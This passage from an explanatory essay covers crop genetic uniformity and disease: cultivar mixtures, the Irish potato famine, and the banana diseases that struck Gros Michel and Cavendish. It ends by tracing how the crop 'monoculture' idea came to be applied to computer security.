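Plants in a mixture have to ripen together, reach a compatible height and produce grain that buyers will accept. Yunnan's farmers rejected mixing seed, but because they harvested by hand, they could plant the two kinds of rice in separate rows and pick them separately, which a combine harvester can't do. Wheat and barley growers have managed by choosing varieties that are alike in everything except resistance, and Mundt notes that mixed barley can satisfy even the malt industry. In the fall of 1998, mixtures covered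 10 percent of soft white winter wheat land in Oregon and nearly 13 percent in Washington. Twenty years later, however, *Unfolding the potential of wheat cultivar mixtures* said that farmers made little use of mixtures and advisers did not encourage them.

Resistant varieties often yield less in healthy years. Suppose one yields 10 percent less than a susceptible variety, and a farmer plants it on 80 percent of a field to stay at the threshold. This reduces the harvest by 8 percent every year. If an epidemic would otherwise destroy 40 percent of the crop, and the mixture prevents all of that loss, the farmer breaks even when epidemics come one year in five. Against a rarer disease, the mixture loses money on average but may still be worth having as insurance. Corn with normal cytoplasm was unusual because it yielded about as much as T-cytoplasm corn, and its extra cost was in detasseling.

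Lower yields from resistant plants can change which mixture is best. *Optimizing crop varietal mixtures for viral disease management* includes this effect in a model of two virus diseases of cassava, a starchy root crop. In the model, resistant plants could protect susceptible ones from brown streak disease but not from mosaic disease, although whiteflies carry both.

Farmers sometimes mix varieties because they can't get enough resistant seed. After wheat blast reached Bangladesh in 2016, breeders released a resistant variety, but its seed remained scarce. In *Mix and manage*, Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues (2024) concluded that mixtures can maintain yield there even when the disease is severe.

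### Differences in the trait under attack

In the model, $m$ is the share of plants that a given pathogen can infect. For the American chestnut and its blight fungus, *Cryphonectria parasitica*, that share was close to 1, no matter how much the trees differed in other ways. The East African corn that Brown described had the same problem with tropical rust.

Overall genetic distance between varieties is therefore a poor guide to protection, and it isn't a reliable guide to yield either. *Neighbor Relatedness Contributes to Improvement in Grain Yields in Rice Cultivar Mixtures* reports that some pairs of rice varieties can yield more when they are closely related. A better measure of protection is the diversity of the genes that plants use to recognize disease. Ridel describes a comparison of eleven modern rice varieties with nine traditional ones from the Yuanyang terraces in Yunnan, where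 farmers grow almost 200 types. The traditional varieties had more diverse immune receptors, the proteins that detect a pathogen's molecules.

In 1970, a single corn hybrid planted half in T-cytoplasm and half in normal cytoplasm would have lost less of its crop than a hundred different hybrids that all had T-cytoplasm. Breeders can plan that kind of variety once they know what a pathogen attacks. Before then, they have to guess which differences will matter. Most of the experiments on other hosts were set up without knowledge of resistance, so their 18 percent reduction roughly indicates how much less protection unplanned variety gives.

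## The Irish potato famine: a uniform crop, a dependent population and a failed relief effort

Late blight, a potato disease, reached Ireland in September 1845. Within about a year it had destroyed nearly all the crop that fed the country's poor. About a million people died in the famine that followed, and roughly another million emigrated. People who warn about uniform crops, and lately about uniform software, often say the Irish starved because they all grew the same potato. The website In Time and Place, for example, calls Irish potato farming a monoculture in which "only a single potato variety was grown: the Lumper".

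Irish farmers grew many potato varieties, and the blight killed the less common ones too. The same disease struck much of Europe, but no other country had a famine on this scale.

### The Lumper and the people who lived on it

Farmers grow potatoes as clones by planting a small tuber or a piece of one with at least one bud. Potato plants also bear berries with true seeds, and each seed carries a new combination of genes. Breeders sow these seeds to find new varieties, as Teagasc (2020), Ireland's state farm research body, explains. Growers then multiply the chosen plant from its tubers, so a potato variety is a single clone however much land it covers. Because farmers eat the same tubers they plant, a family that lost its whole crop had nothing to plant in the spring.

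The Lumper came to Ireland from Scotland early in the nineteenth century. It yielded heavily, tolerated poor soil and seldom failed, but it was watery and tasteless. In *The Lumper Potato and the Famine*, the economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda used tests from the 1830s to estimate that dry matter made up 21 percent of a Lumper and 28 percent of an Apple, the premium variety. Someone living on Lumpers therefore had to eat a third more potatoes by weight to get the same dry matter. In 1834 the English radical William Cobbett heard in Waterford that farmers did not let their laborers taste the Apple potatoes they dug, and sent them to another field to dig Lumpers for their meals.

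By the 1840s a third of the population, especially in the south and west, grew nothing but Lumpers, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Ó Gráda writes in *Ireland's Great Famine* that the poorest third or so, about three million people, ate almost nothing but potatoes. A man in this group ate 4 to 5 kilograms a day for most of the year. Other estimates are that two-fifths of the population depended on potatoes this heavily and another two-fifths relied on them for at least half their diet.

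Living on potatoes was reasonable for poor people. An acre of potatoes could feed a family for almost a year, and no other crop could support a family on so little land. Ireland's potato eaters were healthier and lived longer than the poor elsewhere in Europe. But potatoes were the cheapest food available, so they had nothing cheaper to turn to if the crop failed.

The potato had also been fairly dependable. Frost and less serious diseases had caused partial failures, but the famines of the previous half century were small. The last great famine, in 1740–41, followed a spell of arctic weather. Two historians of Irish food argue in the magazine History Ireland that the country was no more prone to hunger than its neighbors. As with the correlated fields in the earlier example, decades without a disaster were little evidence of how bad one could be.

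### The blight and its origin

*Phytophthora infestans*, which causes late blight, resembles a fungus but belongs to a separate group, the oomycetes. Its spores travel on the wind, germinate on potato leaves and push feeding structures into the living cells. Dead patches appear, and in favorable weather the plant can die within days, according to *Potato improvement through genetic engineering*. The organism also attacks tubers, both in the ground and in storage. An American account of the 1843 outbreak, quoted in Ó Gráda's *The Great Hunger 1845–1850* (2012), describes potatoes rotting with "a very offensive stench".

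Infected tubers also carry the disease from one year to the next. An EBSCO reference article reports that in 1846, Irish farmers planted slightly diseased potatoes from the 1845 harvest and the weather was warm and humid.

Biologists have since recovered the organism's DNA from diseased leaves that nineteenth-century botanists dried and stored. Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013), in *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, sequenced 11 such specimens from Ireland, Britain, continental Europe and North America. All belonged to one strain, named HERB-1, which had barely changed in fifty years. The mitochondrial DNA of two specimens differed by 0.2 letters on average, compared with 3.9 for modern strains of the most similar type. The epidemic was therefore caused by a clonal pathogen infecting clonal potatoes. A potato that could resist the strain in Belgium would probably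 have resisted it in Ireland too.

Another group calls the famine strain FAM-1. In *Global historic pandemics caused by the FAM-1 genotype of Phytophthora infestans*, Saville and Ristaino (2021) tested 140 specimens collected between 1845 and 1991. They found FAM-1 in about 73 percent of the specimens, on six continents, and concluded that it had reached Asia and Africa from Europe.

Researchers still disagree about where *P. infestans* first evolved. One group favors central Mexico, where the organism reproduces sexually and is genetically diverse. Coomber, Saville and colleagues (2025) argue for the Andes in *A pangenome analysis reveals the center of origin and evolutionary history*. They compared 69 genomes of *P. infestans* and its relatives and found that two Andean species were much more closely related to it than two Mexican species were. Within *P. infestans*, the famine-era specimens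 branched off first, and modern Mexican strains branched off later than South American ones. The relationships between species are stronger evidence than this branching order. When Coomber and colleagues modeled movement between populations of *P. infestans*, they left out isolates that did not group with others from the same region, which may have made the history look simpler than it was.

Either way, Europeans had grown potatoes for about three centuries without the disease, so no blight had killed off the more susceptible plants and left farmers with the more resistant ones.

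### Harvests and deaths

| Year | Irish potato harvest | Course of the famine |
|---|---|---|
| 1845 | About a third lost | Hardship, but no significant rise in deaths |
| 1846 | About 88 percent lost | First deaths from starvation in the fall |
| 1847 | Little blight, but a small crop | Death rate more than three times the earlier norm |
| 1848 | Most of the crop lost | Famine continues, lasting into 1850 or 1851 in County Clare |

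The 88 percent figure is an estimate from *The European subsistence crisis of 1845–1850*, in which Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda compare the famine with harvest failures across Europe. The potatoes that survived in 1846 were barely enough, if that, to plant the next crop, so there was very little to eat in 1847 even though the blight had eased.

The figures for the first two years are reconstructions. The government began publishing crop areas and yields only in 1847, when the potato area was no longer typical (Bourke 1959, *The extent of the potato crop in Ireland*). Bourke instead used returns for 1844–46 that had been found in the Public Records Office in Dublin. Some popular accounts, such as Top Crop Manager's *The Lumper a humble potato that changed history*, put the 1845 loss at almost half the crop.

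Ó Gráda calls the total of one million deaths "an informed guess", and published estimates run from 775,000 to 1.5 million because Ireland did not yet register deaths. Workhouses kept nearly complete records, but historians depend on what surviving relatives remembered for deaths at home, and many households had no survivors left in Ireland. Most victims died of typhus, dysentery and other infections rather than outright starvation. Some western counties lost a quarter of their people, while Down and Wexford, on the east coast, lost very few.

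Deaths, emigration and a drop in births reduced the population by about a fifth in four years. Most emigrants paid their own way, and the landless poor could not afford to go. Ó Gráda argues that more public money for passages would have saved lives.

### Other potatoes in Irish fields

Before the Lumper arrived, Irish farmers grew dozens of potato varieties, and an observer in 1812 claimed that every county had its favorite. The Lumper displaced many of them, but Ó Gráda thinks historians have exaggerated the extent. In a government inquiry of 1835–36, only 21 of more than 1,500 witnesses volunteered complaints about the quality of the local potatoes, and nine of those complaints came from Galway and Mayo, in the west. In 1945–46, when folklore collectors asked about the famine, people named Cups, Pink Eyes, Skerry Blues, Thistlewhippers, Millers' Thumbs and many more. Some of these names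 may refer to the same potato, and others to varieties that arrived after the famine, so the list isn't a reliable guide to how many varieties were grown at the time.

Ó Gráda also notes that all the other commonly grown varieties succumbed to the blight. Teagasc describes the Lumper as especially susceptible, and both statements can be true. The size of the loss limits how much better the other varieties can have done. If Lumpers normally made up half the harvest and the blight destroyed all of them in 1846, the other varieties must have lost 76 percent for the country to lose 88 percent of its potatoes. If Lumpers made up two-thirds of the harvest, the others still lost at least 64 percent.

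Yoshida and colleagues describe all the potato varieties then grown in Europe and North America, not only Ireland's, as fully susceptible to the blight. Belgium lost 87 percent of its potatoes in 1845, a far larger share than Ireland did, probably because the blight had reached Belgium by June but did not reach all of Ireland until after mid-September.

### The same blight in other countries

Vanhaute and colleagues give normal potato consumption and the fall in yields for several countries. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how much food each person lost to the blight in 1846, assuming that the amount of potatoes people ate fell in proportion to the yield.

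| Country | Potatoes eaten per person per day before the blight | Yield loss, 1845 | Yield loss, 1846 | Potatoes lost per person per day, 1846 | Deaths in 1847 compared with normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2.1 kg | 30% | 88% | 1.8 kg | More than three times as many |
| Prussia | 1.0–1.1 kg | No figure | 47% | 0.5 kg | About 40% more |
| Netherlands | 0.7 kg | 71% | 56% | 0.4 kg | 32% more |
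| Belgium | 0.5–0.6 kg | 87% | 43% | 0.2 kg | 30% more |
| France | 0.5 kg | 20% | 19% | 0.1 kg | 4–5% more |

Ireland lost more potatoes per person in 1846 than the average person in any other country on the list ate in a normal year. Belgium had about 40,000 to 50,000 excess deaths between 1846 and 1848, or roughly 1 percent of its population, compared with 12 percent in Ireland.

Even those deaths were not all due to the potato failure. In 1846 the rye harvest fell by 43 to 50 percent in Belgium, the Netherlands and Prussia, where bread mattered more than potatoes. Malaria also killed many people on the Dutch coast. In 1845 the Belgians and Dutch had lost most of their potatoes but still had grain, and they got through the year without great difficulty.

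The Scottish Highlands are a closer match for Ireland. Highlanders ate nearly as many potatoes as the Irish, lost about 80 percent of the crop in 1846 and lived under the same government in London, yet deaths rose only for a few months. The historian Tom Devine, whose work Vanhaute and colleagues summarize, gives several reasons. Far fewer people were at risk, and they depended less on a single crop. They could also find temporary work in the industrial Lowlands. Highland landlords, many of them prosperous from sheep farming, provided food and jobs and reduced rents, and the Free Church of Scotland also organized help. But landlords also cleared tenants off the land, often paying for their passage overseas, and some districts lost a third to a half of their people between 1841 and 1861.

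The Highlands show that people could survive losing most of a potato crop, but the measures used there might not have worked in Ireland, where there were three million people to feed.

### Relief, land and food exports

The British government's first large relief program in Ireland was public works. In the spring of 1847 it employed 700,000 people, about one in twelve people in Ireland. The wages were too low to feed a family, the jobs often did not go to the neediest, and hungry people in thin clothes had to work outdoors through the winter. The government then replaced the works with free soup kitchens, which at their peak fed three million people a day. Deaths seem to have fallen while the kitchens were open, although Ó Gráda notes doubts about how much thin gruel helped people with weakened stomachs.

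When food prices dropped that summer, ministers decided that Irish taxpayers could pay for any further relief through the workhouses. These were overcrowded and full of infection, and about a quarter of all the famine's victims died in them. To qualify for relief, a family had to give up any land beyond a quarter of an acre, so smallholders who accepted it lost land they would need to grow food later.

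Many ministers and officials wanted the famine to reform Irish farming, and some saw the blight as God's remedy for overpopulation. Traditional accounts contrast Lord John Russell's harsh Whig government with Sir Robert Peel's more humane Conservative one, which fell in July 1846. Ó Gráda considers this contrast too simple, because Peel had faced a much milder crisis and broadly supported Russell's policy afterward.

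Ireland's system of landholding made relief harder. Many landlords lived elsewhere and were heavily in debt. When their rental income fell by up to a third, many evicted tenants instead of supporting them. In Flanders, by contrast, village councils and local notables ran the relief effort, and about two-fifths of people in the worst-hit districts received aid.

Ireland normally sold grain and meat to England, and the government refused to ban these exports during the famine. Belgium banned food exports in September 1845 and bought grain abroad. The Netherlands kept its trade open, and its exports rose during the crisis. Deaths in 1847 rose by about the same proportion in Belgium and the Netherlands, so the Belgian ban does not appear to have made a decisive difference, although the Dutch malaria epidemic makes the comparison less certain. A ban would have kept food in Ireland, but people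 whose only wealth was a potato patch would still have needed money or free distribution to get it.

### How historians weigh the causes

Historians agree that the blight destroyed the crop but disagree about why so many people then died. One side holds that the poor starved because they had no means of getting food, and that a government committed to free trade and to breaking up peasant society refused to provide it. The other holds that the shortage was too vast for any government of the time to prevent a catastrophe. Vanhaute and colleagues observe that even if the second view is right, ministers had choices and made them on ideological grounds. Ó Gráda similarly argues that the crisis was apocalyptic but that the government's stinginess must have raised the death toll.

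The two arguments fit different years. The shortage was at its worst in the winter of 1846–47, when grain harvests had failed across northwestern Europe and officials had little time to replace the food lost to blight. That defense is much weaker from the summer of 1847, when the famine still had three years to run. Grain was cheap by then, which suggests that supplies were plentiful, and the state had just reached as many people through soup kitchens as had lived on potatoes alone.

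Assigning each cause a percentage of the deaths makes little sense, because the causes worked together. Resistant potatoes would have prevented a crop failure on this scale. With a more varied diet, Ireland's losses might have been closer to Belgium's. Better relief would have saved many people, but nobody can say how many.

### What different potatoes could have changed

Planting a wider mix of the existing varieties would have helped little in 1845, because nearly all plants of every variety were susceptible. Irish farmers had no resistant potato to return to, whereas American seed companies could return to resistant corn within two years after the 1970 blight because they already had the parent plants.

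Resistance to the blight existed in wild potatoes, mostly from Mexico. *P. infestans* infects a plant by releasing proteins into its cells, and some wild potatoes have genes that let them detect one of these proteins and stop the infection. Breeders first crossed such genes into cultivated potatoes early in the twentieth century. Yoshida and colleagues found that the famine strain had intact versions of the proteins that four of these genes detect, so potatoes with any of the four would probably have resisted it. They looked for one of the genes, *R3a*, in the potato DNA preserved in the old leaves and did not find it.

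Such protection rarely lasts. After breeders introduced *R3a*, forms of the organism that it could not detect became common. Coomber, Saville and Ristaino report in *Evolution of Phytophthora infestans on its potato host* that the organism has quickly overcome most of the resistance genes breeders have used. *High Genotypic Polymorphism and Extensive Gene Flow Drive the Population Dynamics*, a 2026 study of the disease in southwestern China, still ranks late blight among the world's most destructive potato diseases. A varied set of resistance genes would have given Irish farmers some protection, but the farmers would have needed new genes as the organism changed.

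Growing other crops would have protected people better, since *P. infestans* infects only potatoes, tomatoes and their close relatives. A family that got half its food from oats would have kept that half in 1846. Most of the poor had too little land to do this, so their dependence on one food resulted more from rents and poverty than from their choice of potato variety.

Blight ruined Irish potatoes again in the early 1860s and late 1870s. People in the west went hungry, but Ó Gráda finds no significant rise in deaths. After the failure of 1879, farmers turned to the Champion, a Scottish variety with some resistance to the strain then circulating. Its share of the Irish potato crop rose from 27 percent in 1880 to 80 percent in 1894. By then the crop was probably at least as uniform as in 1845, but its main variety could partly withstand the blight, and far fewer people depended entirely on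 potatoes for food.

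## Bananas: replacing one clone with another

Banana exporters responded to the failure of one dominant clone by planting another, as Irish farmers had done with the Champion potato. For about seventy years, nearly every banana sold in the United States was a Gros Michel. A soil fungus made that variety too costly to grow on large plantations, and by 1965 the main companies had replaced it with Cavendish, a group of very similar clones. Another form of the fungus is now killing Cavendish.

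### Seedless plants

Wild bananas are full of hard seeds. Edible bananas develop fruit without pollination, and early farmers probably favored the plants with the fewest seeds. Gros Michel and Cavendish are also triploid: their cells have three sets of chromosomes instead of the usual two. Three sets don't divide evenly when a plant makes pollen and egg cells, so most of those cells fail. Growers multiply the plants from shoots that rise from the underground stem, and since the early 1970s they have also used laboratory tissue culture (Ordonez, Seidl and colleagues, 2015, *Worse Comes to Worst*). Both methods produce copies of the parent.

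The lack of seeds makes bananas very hard to breed. Soluri (2008), in *Consumo de massas, biodiversidade e fitomelhoramento da banana de exportação*, describes an attempt in Trinidad in the 1920s. Breeders pollinated about 20,000 flowers and got fewer than 200 seeds, fifty of them empty. Seventeen seeds germinated, and five plants lived long enough to bear fruit. Gros Michel sets a few seeds when breeders use pollen from wild bananas, but Cavendish is effectively sterile, so breeders can't simply cross a resistance gene into it as they would with corn.

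Bananas grown for export are far more uniform than the crop as a whole. Ploetz's two-part review, *Panama Disease* (2005), counts about 1,000 varieties in 50 subgroups. One subgroup, Cavendish, accounted for 41 percent of world production (13 percent for export and 28 percent for local markets). *Comparative genomics-based development of a LAMP assay* (2026) gives Cavendish 99 percent of exports and more than 40 percent of production, while *Identifying bacterial and fungal communities associated with Fusarium-wilt symptomatic and non-symptomatic* plants (2025) gives 95 and 50 percent.

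### The slow loss of Gros Michel

Gros Michel reached Jamaica from Martinique in the 1830s and spread from there to Central America. Its thick skin and compact bunches let shippers load whole bunches without packing them. By 1926 the United Fruit Company, the largest exporter, had 70,000 hectares of bananas, virtually all Gros Michel.

Panama disease comes from the fungus *Fusarium oxysporum* f. sp. *cubense*. It enters through the roots and blocks the vessels that carry water up the plant, so the leaves turn yellow and wilt. Growers spread it by planting infected shoots, some of which looked healthy. It also traveled in drainage water and with workers and pack animals. Growers in Panama and Costa Rica saw the disease around 1890. It was serious in Costa Rica and Suriname by the 1910s, in Honduras and Guatemala in the 1920s, and in Jamaica in the 1930s.

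Companies first used quarantines and chemicals and destroyed sick plants. In 1923 a United Fruit scientist reported that twenty years of such efforts had failed. The company then moved its plantations to escape the disease. It abandoned at least 50,000 hectares on the Atlantic side of Central America before 1960 and cleared new land elsewhere, but infected planting material carried the fungus there.

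As clean land ran short, United Fruit began flooding old fields for three to eight months to kill the fungus. By the mid-1950s about half of its Honduran bananas came from these fields, but the disease returned within about five years. Ploetz puts total losses up to 1960 at about $400 million (at least $2.3 billion in 2000 dollars).

The fungus is hard to remove because it forms thick-walled resting spores in dying plants. These lie dormant in the soil until chemicals from the roots of a banana plant or another host stimulate them to germinate. *The Epidemiology of Fusarium Wilt of Banana* (2019) cites a survival time of 40 years in abandoned fields and suggests it may be much longer. Crop rotation and leaving the ground bare are both unlikely to clear the soil.

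The corn blight did most of its damage in one summer, whereas losses from Panama disease accumulated over decades. In the late 1940s Standard Fruit, a rival of United Fruit, was losing 10 to 15 percent of its productive land each year. The percentage of corn lost in 1970 was close to that, but corn farmers could replant the same fields with resistant seed. A banana company losing land at that rate would lose half of it in four to seven years unless it brought new land into production.

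The slow pace also made it easier to put off a decision. The corn seed companies had to find a replacement within months, while United Fruit could keep growing Gros Michel as long as it could find or reclaim enough land.

### From rejected fruit to industry standard

Resistant bananas were available for most of this time. In 1910 an American researcher in Cuba recommended a Cavendish variety. United Fruit supplied another to Suriname that year, then said it couldn't sell the fruit because it spoiled quickly and ripened unevenly. In the 1920s companies tried Lacatán, also a Cavendish, but a fungus rotted the stalks, and the fruit fell off the bunches in the ripening rooms.

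In 1927, 108 people in Honduras petitioned to grow the Lacatán banana near the village of La Masica, on land that Standard Fruit had abandoned because of Panama disease. They offered to sell the company their harvest if it could find a market.

Breeders also had trouble satisfying the market. By 1928 United Fruit's researchers had bred 14 seedless, edible hybrids, but one researcher complained that none matched the fruit the public recognized as bananas.

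Cavendish eventually succeeded because buyers and shippers changed their practices. After the Second World War, the British food ministry controlled all of the country's banana imports, and in 1947 it agreed to accept Lacatán. In the American trade, Standard Fruit protected the delicate skin by shipping the fruit in cardboard boxes.

United Fruit held out longer, partly because its managers felt that giving up Gros Michel would betray the company's standards. Its profits fell from $66 million in 1950 to $2 million in 1960, although legal troubles and a glut of bananas contributed. In 1959 a new chief executive ordered more Cavendish, and by 1965 the company had converted all its Central American production. One of its replacements, Valery, came from a plant a company scientist had collected in Saigon in 1925.

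The disease ended Gros Michel's role as the main export banana, but the plant survives. The 2025 study of bacterial and fungal communities compared healthy and diseased Gros Michel plants in Ecuador, and breeders kept using Highgate, a dwarf form of the variety, after the trade switched. Popular accounts often say instead that the disease destroyed Gros Michel altogether. EarthDate, for example, says the fungus "wiped out the entire crop" and made the variety virtually extinct, and UMass Amherst's *The Banana Apocalypse is Near* quotes a biologist calling it "functionally extinct".

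### Why the trade chose one clone again

Importers receive bananas green and ripen them with controlled temperatures and ethylene gas. If two varieties ripen at different speeds, the importer has to handle them separately or risk selling fruit that is too green or too soft. Shippers can use the same boxes and temperature for a uniform cargo. Shops get fruit that looks and tastes as customers expect, and growers can plant the most productive variety everywhere. Cavendish yields up to 60 tonnes per hectare on modern plantations, according to a trade study quoted in Visualizing the Americas' *Alternatives to “Free Trade” Bananas*.

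The switch to Cavendish strengthened these incentives. Ploetz describes how plantations now needed cableways to carry the bunches, tanks to wash off the sap, fungicide sprays and packing lines. A new variety had to suit this equipment as well as please consumers. Soluri notes that some hybrids that would have been acceptable in the Gros Michel era no longer met the market's standards in the 1960s.

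A company that added a second variety would have paid for separate handling and marketing every year to guard against a disease that might not arrive for decades. Corn seed companies had a similar reason not to keep part of their seed in normal cytoplasm. But the banana companies had fewer alternatives. Standard Fruit shipped I.C.2, a British hybrid, from 1944 to 1954, but American buyers disliked its small bunches, and it proved susceptible to Panama disease in Honduras. Mixing varieties could have protected the trade only if it had other resistant bananas that it could sell.

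The companies could have put more effort into finding one, but research on Panama disease fell sharply after the conversion to Cavendish. United Fruit kept a breeding program, but in 1984, after 25 years without a marketable variety, its successor company donated the program to FHIA, a Honduran research foundation.

### Tropical race 4

Cavendish plants in Taiwan began to die of Panama disease in the late 1960s. Cold seemed to explain the outbreak, because pathologists had seen the same thing in other places with cool winters, including the Canary Islands and South Africa, and thought that cold weakened the plants. In Queensland, for instance, one Cavendish variety photosynthesized 75 percent less in winter.

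In the early 1990s, however, new Cavendish plantations failed in Malaysia and Indonesia, where the climate was warm and the plants were otherwise healthy. The cause was a form of the fungus now known as tropical race 4, or TR4. Ploetz thinks TR4 may have caused the Taiwanese losses too. If so, researchers had blamed the local climate for damage done by a new strain, much as Duvick did with the Philippine corn.

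TR4 doesn't descend from race 1, the older form of the fungus. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Accessory genes in tropical race 4 contributed to the recent resurgence*, compared the genomes of 35 strains of the banana fungus from around the world. All the race 4 strains formed one group, while strains of races 1 and 2 fell into two others. *Long-Read Draft Genome Sequences of Two Fusarium oxysporum f. sp. cubense Isolates* (2025) also places race 1 and TR4 in distinct lineages. Some researchers had thought the fungus couldn't evolve to attack Cavendish, because Cavendish had grown for decades in soils where race 1 had killed Gros Michel.

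Cavendish's long success in Central America was therefore good evidence that it could resist the fungus in the soil there, but not that it could resist separate populations of the fungus in Southeast Asia. TR4 probably originated in Indonesia or Malaysia, part of the region where bananas evolved.

Ma and colleagues infected Cavendish plants with one strain of either TR4 or race 1 and measured how much of the RNA in the infected tissue came from the fungus. The share was 12 percent for TR4 and 2 percent for race 1 after 18 hours, and 57 percent and 31 percent after 56 hours. Race 1 can infect Cavendish, but it grows more slowly than TR4 and causes only limited symptoms.

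TR4 also responds differently to the plant's defenses. When the researchers exposed both races to a form of jasmonic acid, a plant defense hormone, the signal from a dye that detects nitric oxide rose about 4.5-fold in TR4. Race 1 showed no such burst. TR4 caused much less disease after the team removed two genes involved in making nitric oxide, according to UMass Amherst. The team suspects that nitric oxide disables the plant's defenses but doesn't yet know exactly how, so it can only partly explain why Cavendish resists Race 1 but not TR4.

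### Where TR4 has spread

Ordonez and colleagues compared the DNA of TR4 from Jordan, Lebanon, Pakistan and the Philippines with a reference strain. The sequences differed at only about 0.01 percent of positions, which suggests that a single clone of the fungus had spread between these countries. Both the pathogen and the crop were clonal, as in the Irish famine.

| Place | First detection or report of TR4 |
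|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1989, although Cavendish began dying in the late 1960s |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Early 1990s |
| Australia | 1997 in the Northern Territory, 2015 in Queensland |
| Philippines | Early 2000s |
| Jordan and Mozambique | 2013 |
| Pakistan, Lebanon and India | By 2015 |
| Vietnam and Laos | 2016 |
| Myanmar and Israel | 2018 |
| Colombia | August 2019 |
| Peru | April 2021 |
| Venezuela | January 2023 |
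| Ecuador | September 2025 |

The list is incomplete. *Navigating Fusarium wilt of bananas* (2026) counts 23 affected countries, while the 2025 study of Gros Michel in Ecuador gives more than 27. Mainland China is one of the affected countries. As Cavendish growing declined in southern China, large-scale production expanded in Vietnam and neighboring countries, according to *The Evolving Threat of Fusarium Wilt TR4* (2025). United Fruit had also moved its plantations because of Fusarium wilt.

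Latin America supplied 60 percent of the world's banana exports in 2022. Ecuador, the largest exporter, found its first TR4 case in the southern province of El Oro (Diario Correo). In July 2026 the country's plant health agency confirmed a second case on a property bordering the first farm (Espinoza Gutiérrez, 2026, *Ecuador confirms second TR4 case, activates massive nationwide contingency plan*).

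The specialist Freddy Magdama warned of containment failures and said that El Niño could speed up the spread (Zumba, 2026, *Freddy Magdama*). In late September, the authorities were still monitoring two outbreaks. They reported 96.75 percent compliance on monitored farms (Agualongo Cruz, 2026, *A un año del Fusarium R4T, Ecuador reporta cumplimiento del 96,75%*). The only new outbreak was next to the first, which is encouraging, but infected plants can take a long time to show symptoms, so the fungus may already be elsewhere.

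TR4 also threatens people who grow bananas for food, because it attacks plantains and many local varieties. Ploetz estimated that the types at risk make up more than 80 percent of world production. But *Optimization of a CRISPR-Cas9 in vitro protocol for targeting the SIX9 gene* (2025) cites a forecast that TR4 will affect only about 17 percent of the world's banana land by 2040.

### Quarantine and resistant bananas

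Quarantine is the main defense because growers have no practical way to clear infested soil. It includes destroying infected plants and controlling the movement of plants, soil, tools and footwear. These measures can slow the spread of TR4, but they haven't stopped it from reaching new continents.

The Taiwan Banana Research Institute has selected Cavendish plants with partial resistance from the chance variants that tissue culture produces. Plantings of the best variants lose 5 to 15 percent of their plants per crop. That is tolerable in Taiwan, where farmers replant every year. Elsewhere growers take several crops from one planting, and at a loss of 10 percent per crop, 41 percent of the plants would be gone after five crops.

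Genetic modification can add resistance without crossing Cavendish with another banana. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology inserted *RGA2*, a gene from a wild banana, into Cavendish to make a resistant variety called QCAV-4. Australian regulators approved it for commercial growing and for food in 2024. The university said at the time that it had no plans to sell the fruit and would keep the variety in reserve in case TR4 devastated Australian production. The same group has also been working on gene editing to increase the activity of Cavendish's own version of the gene, which is barely active. That approach was still experimental when regulators approved QCAV-4.

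Conventional breeders have produced vigorous, disease-resistant hybrids, including some that farmers grow for local markets in Latin America and the Caribbean. These hybrids have tended to spoil too soon for export or not taste good enough. Wild bananas offer more sources of resistance, and *Navigating Fusarium wilt of bananas* presents a set of resistant types for further use. As of 2026, no resistant variety had replaced Cavendish in the export trade.

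Any new variety also needs testing in several regions. One irradiated Cavendish selection resisted race 4 in Queensland but not in a test plot in Taiwan. Bodles Altafort, a Jamaican hybrid, resisted race 1 but succumbed to race 2 in India.

QCAV-4 would probably be the easiest replacement for the trade to adopt, since it is still a Cavendish and should suit the same boxes and ripening rooms. But if exporters planted it everywhere, they would again depend on a single clone, protected from TR4 by one resistance gene.

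## How crop disease became a comparison for software and AI

Computer scientists borrowed ideas from ecology and immunology before they borrowed any from farming. After the Morris worm spread across the Internet in 1988, two researchers noticed that it could infect only a few types of machine. *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley, 1997) traces the idea that variety could protect computers back to that observation. The paper's own examples are ecosystems that lose species, inbred animals, and immune systems, which help contain disease because they differ between individuals.

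Computers were alike in many ways that users never notice, such as where a program keeps its data in memory, and attackers often relied on those details. Forrest and colleagues wanted to randomize them automatically rather than ask people to buy different products. They altered a compiler, the software that turns source code into a working program, so that it added a random 8 to 64 bytes to larger blocks of memory. This stopped an attack that relied on overfilling a block of known size in a Linux printing program, and it had a negligible effect on speed in their tests. Mixtures of similar wheat or barley varieties work on the same principle.

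People were comparing software to farm crops by about 1999. A newspaper column from around then, PBN's *Add 'digital monoculture' to dangers awaiting us*, mentions that people had begun to use "monoculture" for Microsoft's dominance and that farm monocultures are prone to blight.

### Cotton, potatoes and Windows

In January 2002 the Internet specialist John Quarterman published "Monoculture Considered Harmful" in the journal *First Monday*. Its abstract, which Dash (2006) quotes in a blog post of the same name, suggests a parallel between the Internet and the cotton economy of the American South, which a beetle, the boll weevil, devastated in the early twentieth century. Georgia's cotton harvest fell from 2.8 million bales in 1914, the year before the weevil arrived, to 600,000 within ten years. Dash blames the planting of nearly all the cotton from one species, but adds that the region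 began to recover only when farmers took up other crops, notably peanuts. The weevil is therefore mainly an example of dependence on a single crop, as in Ireland, rather than of genetic uniformity within one.

Quarterman also co-wrote, with six others, the report that made the comparison famous. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) warned that one attack could disrupt much of society because most computers ran Microsoft Windows, which had 94 percent of the US consumer market in 2002. They thought the reasons for avoiding reliance on one operating system were "just as reasonable and obvious as avoiding monoculture in farming". They named no particular crop failure, and mentioned only farmers who survive "the next blight" because they grow more than one crop.

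Geer and colleagues argued mostly from engineering. Spare machines protect against random faults, because two machines seldom break at once. But spares with the same flaw don't protect against what the report calls cascade failure, in which an attack passes from one machine to the next. The Slammer worm had spread this way, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. They proposed that no operating system should run more than half the computers in a critical industry or a government, which they said would "moot monoculture risk".

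That was too optimistic. A 50 percent cap halves the number of machines that one attack can infect, but under the threshold model for crop mixtures, an epidemic dies out only if the susceptible share is below $1/R_0$, where $R_0$ is the average number of new infections each infection causes when every host is susceptible. If each copy of a worm would infect 100 machines on an all-Windows network, it would still infect 50 on a half-Windows one, so the worm would keep spreading.

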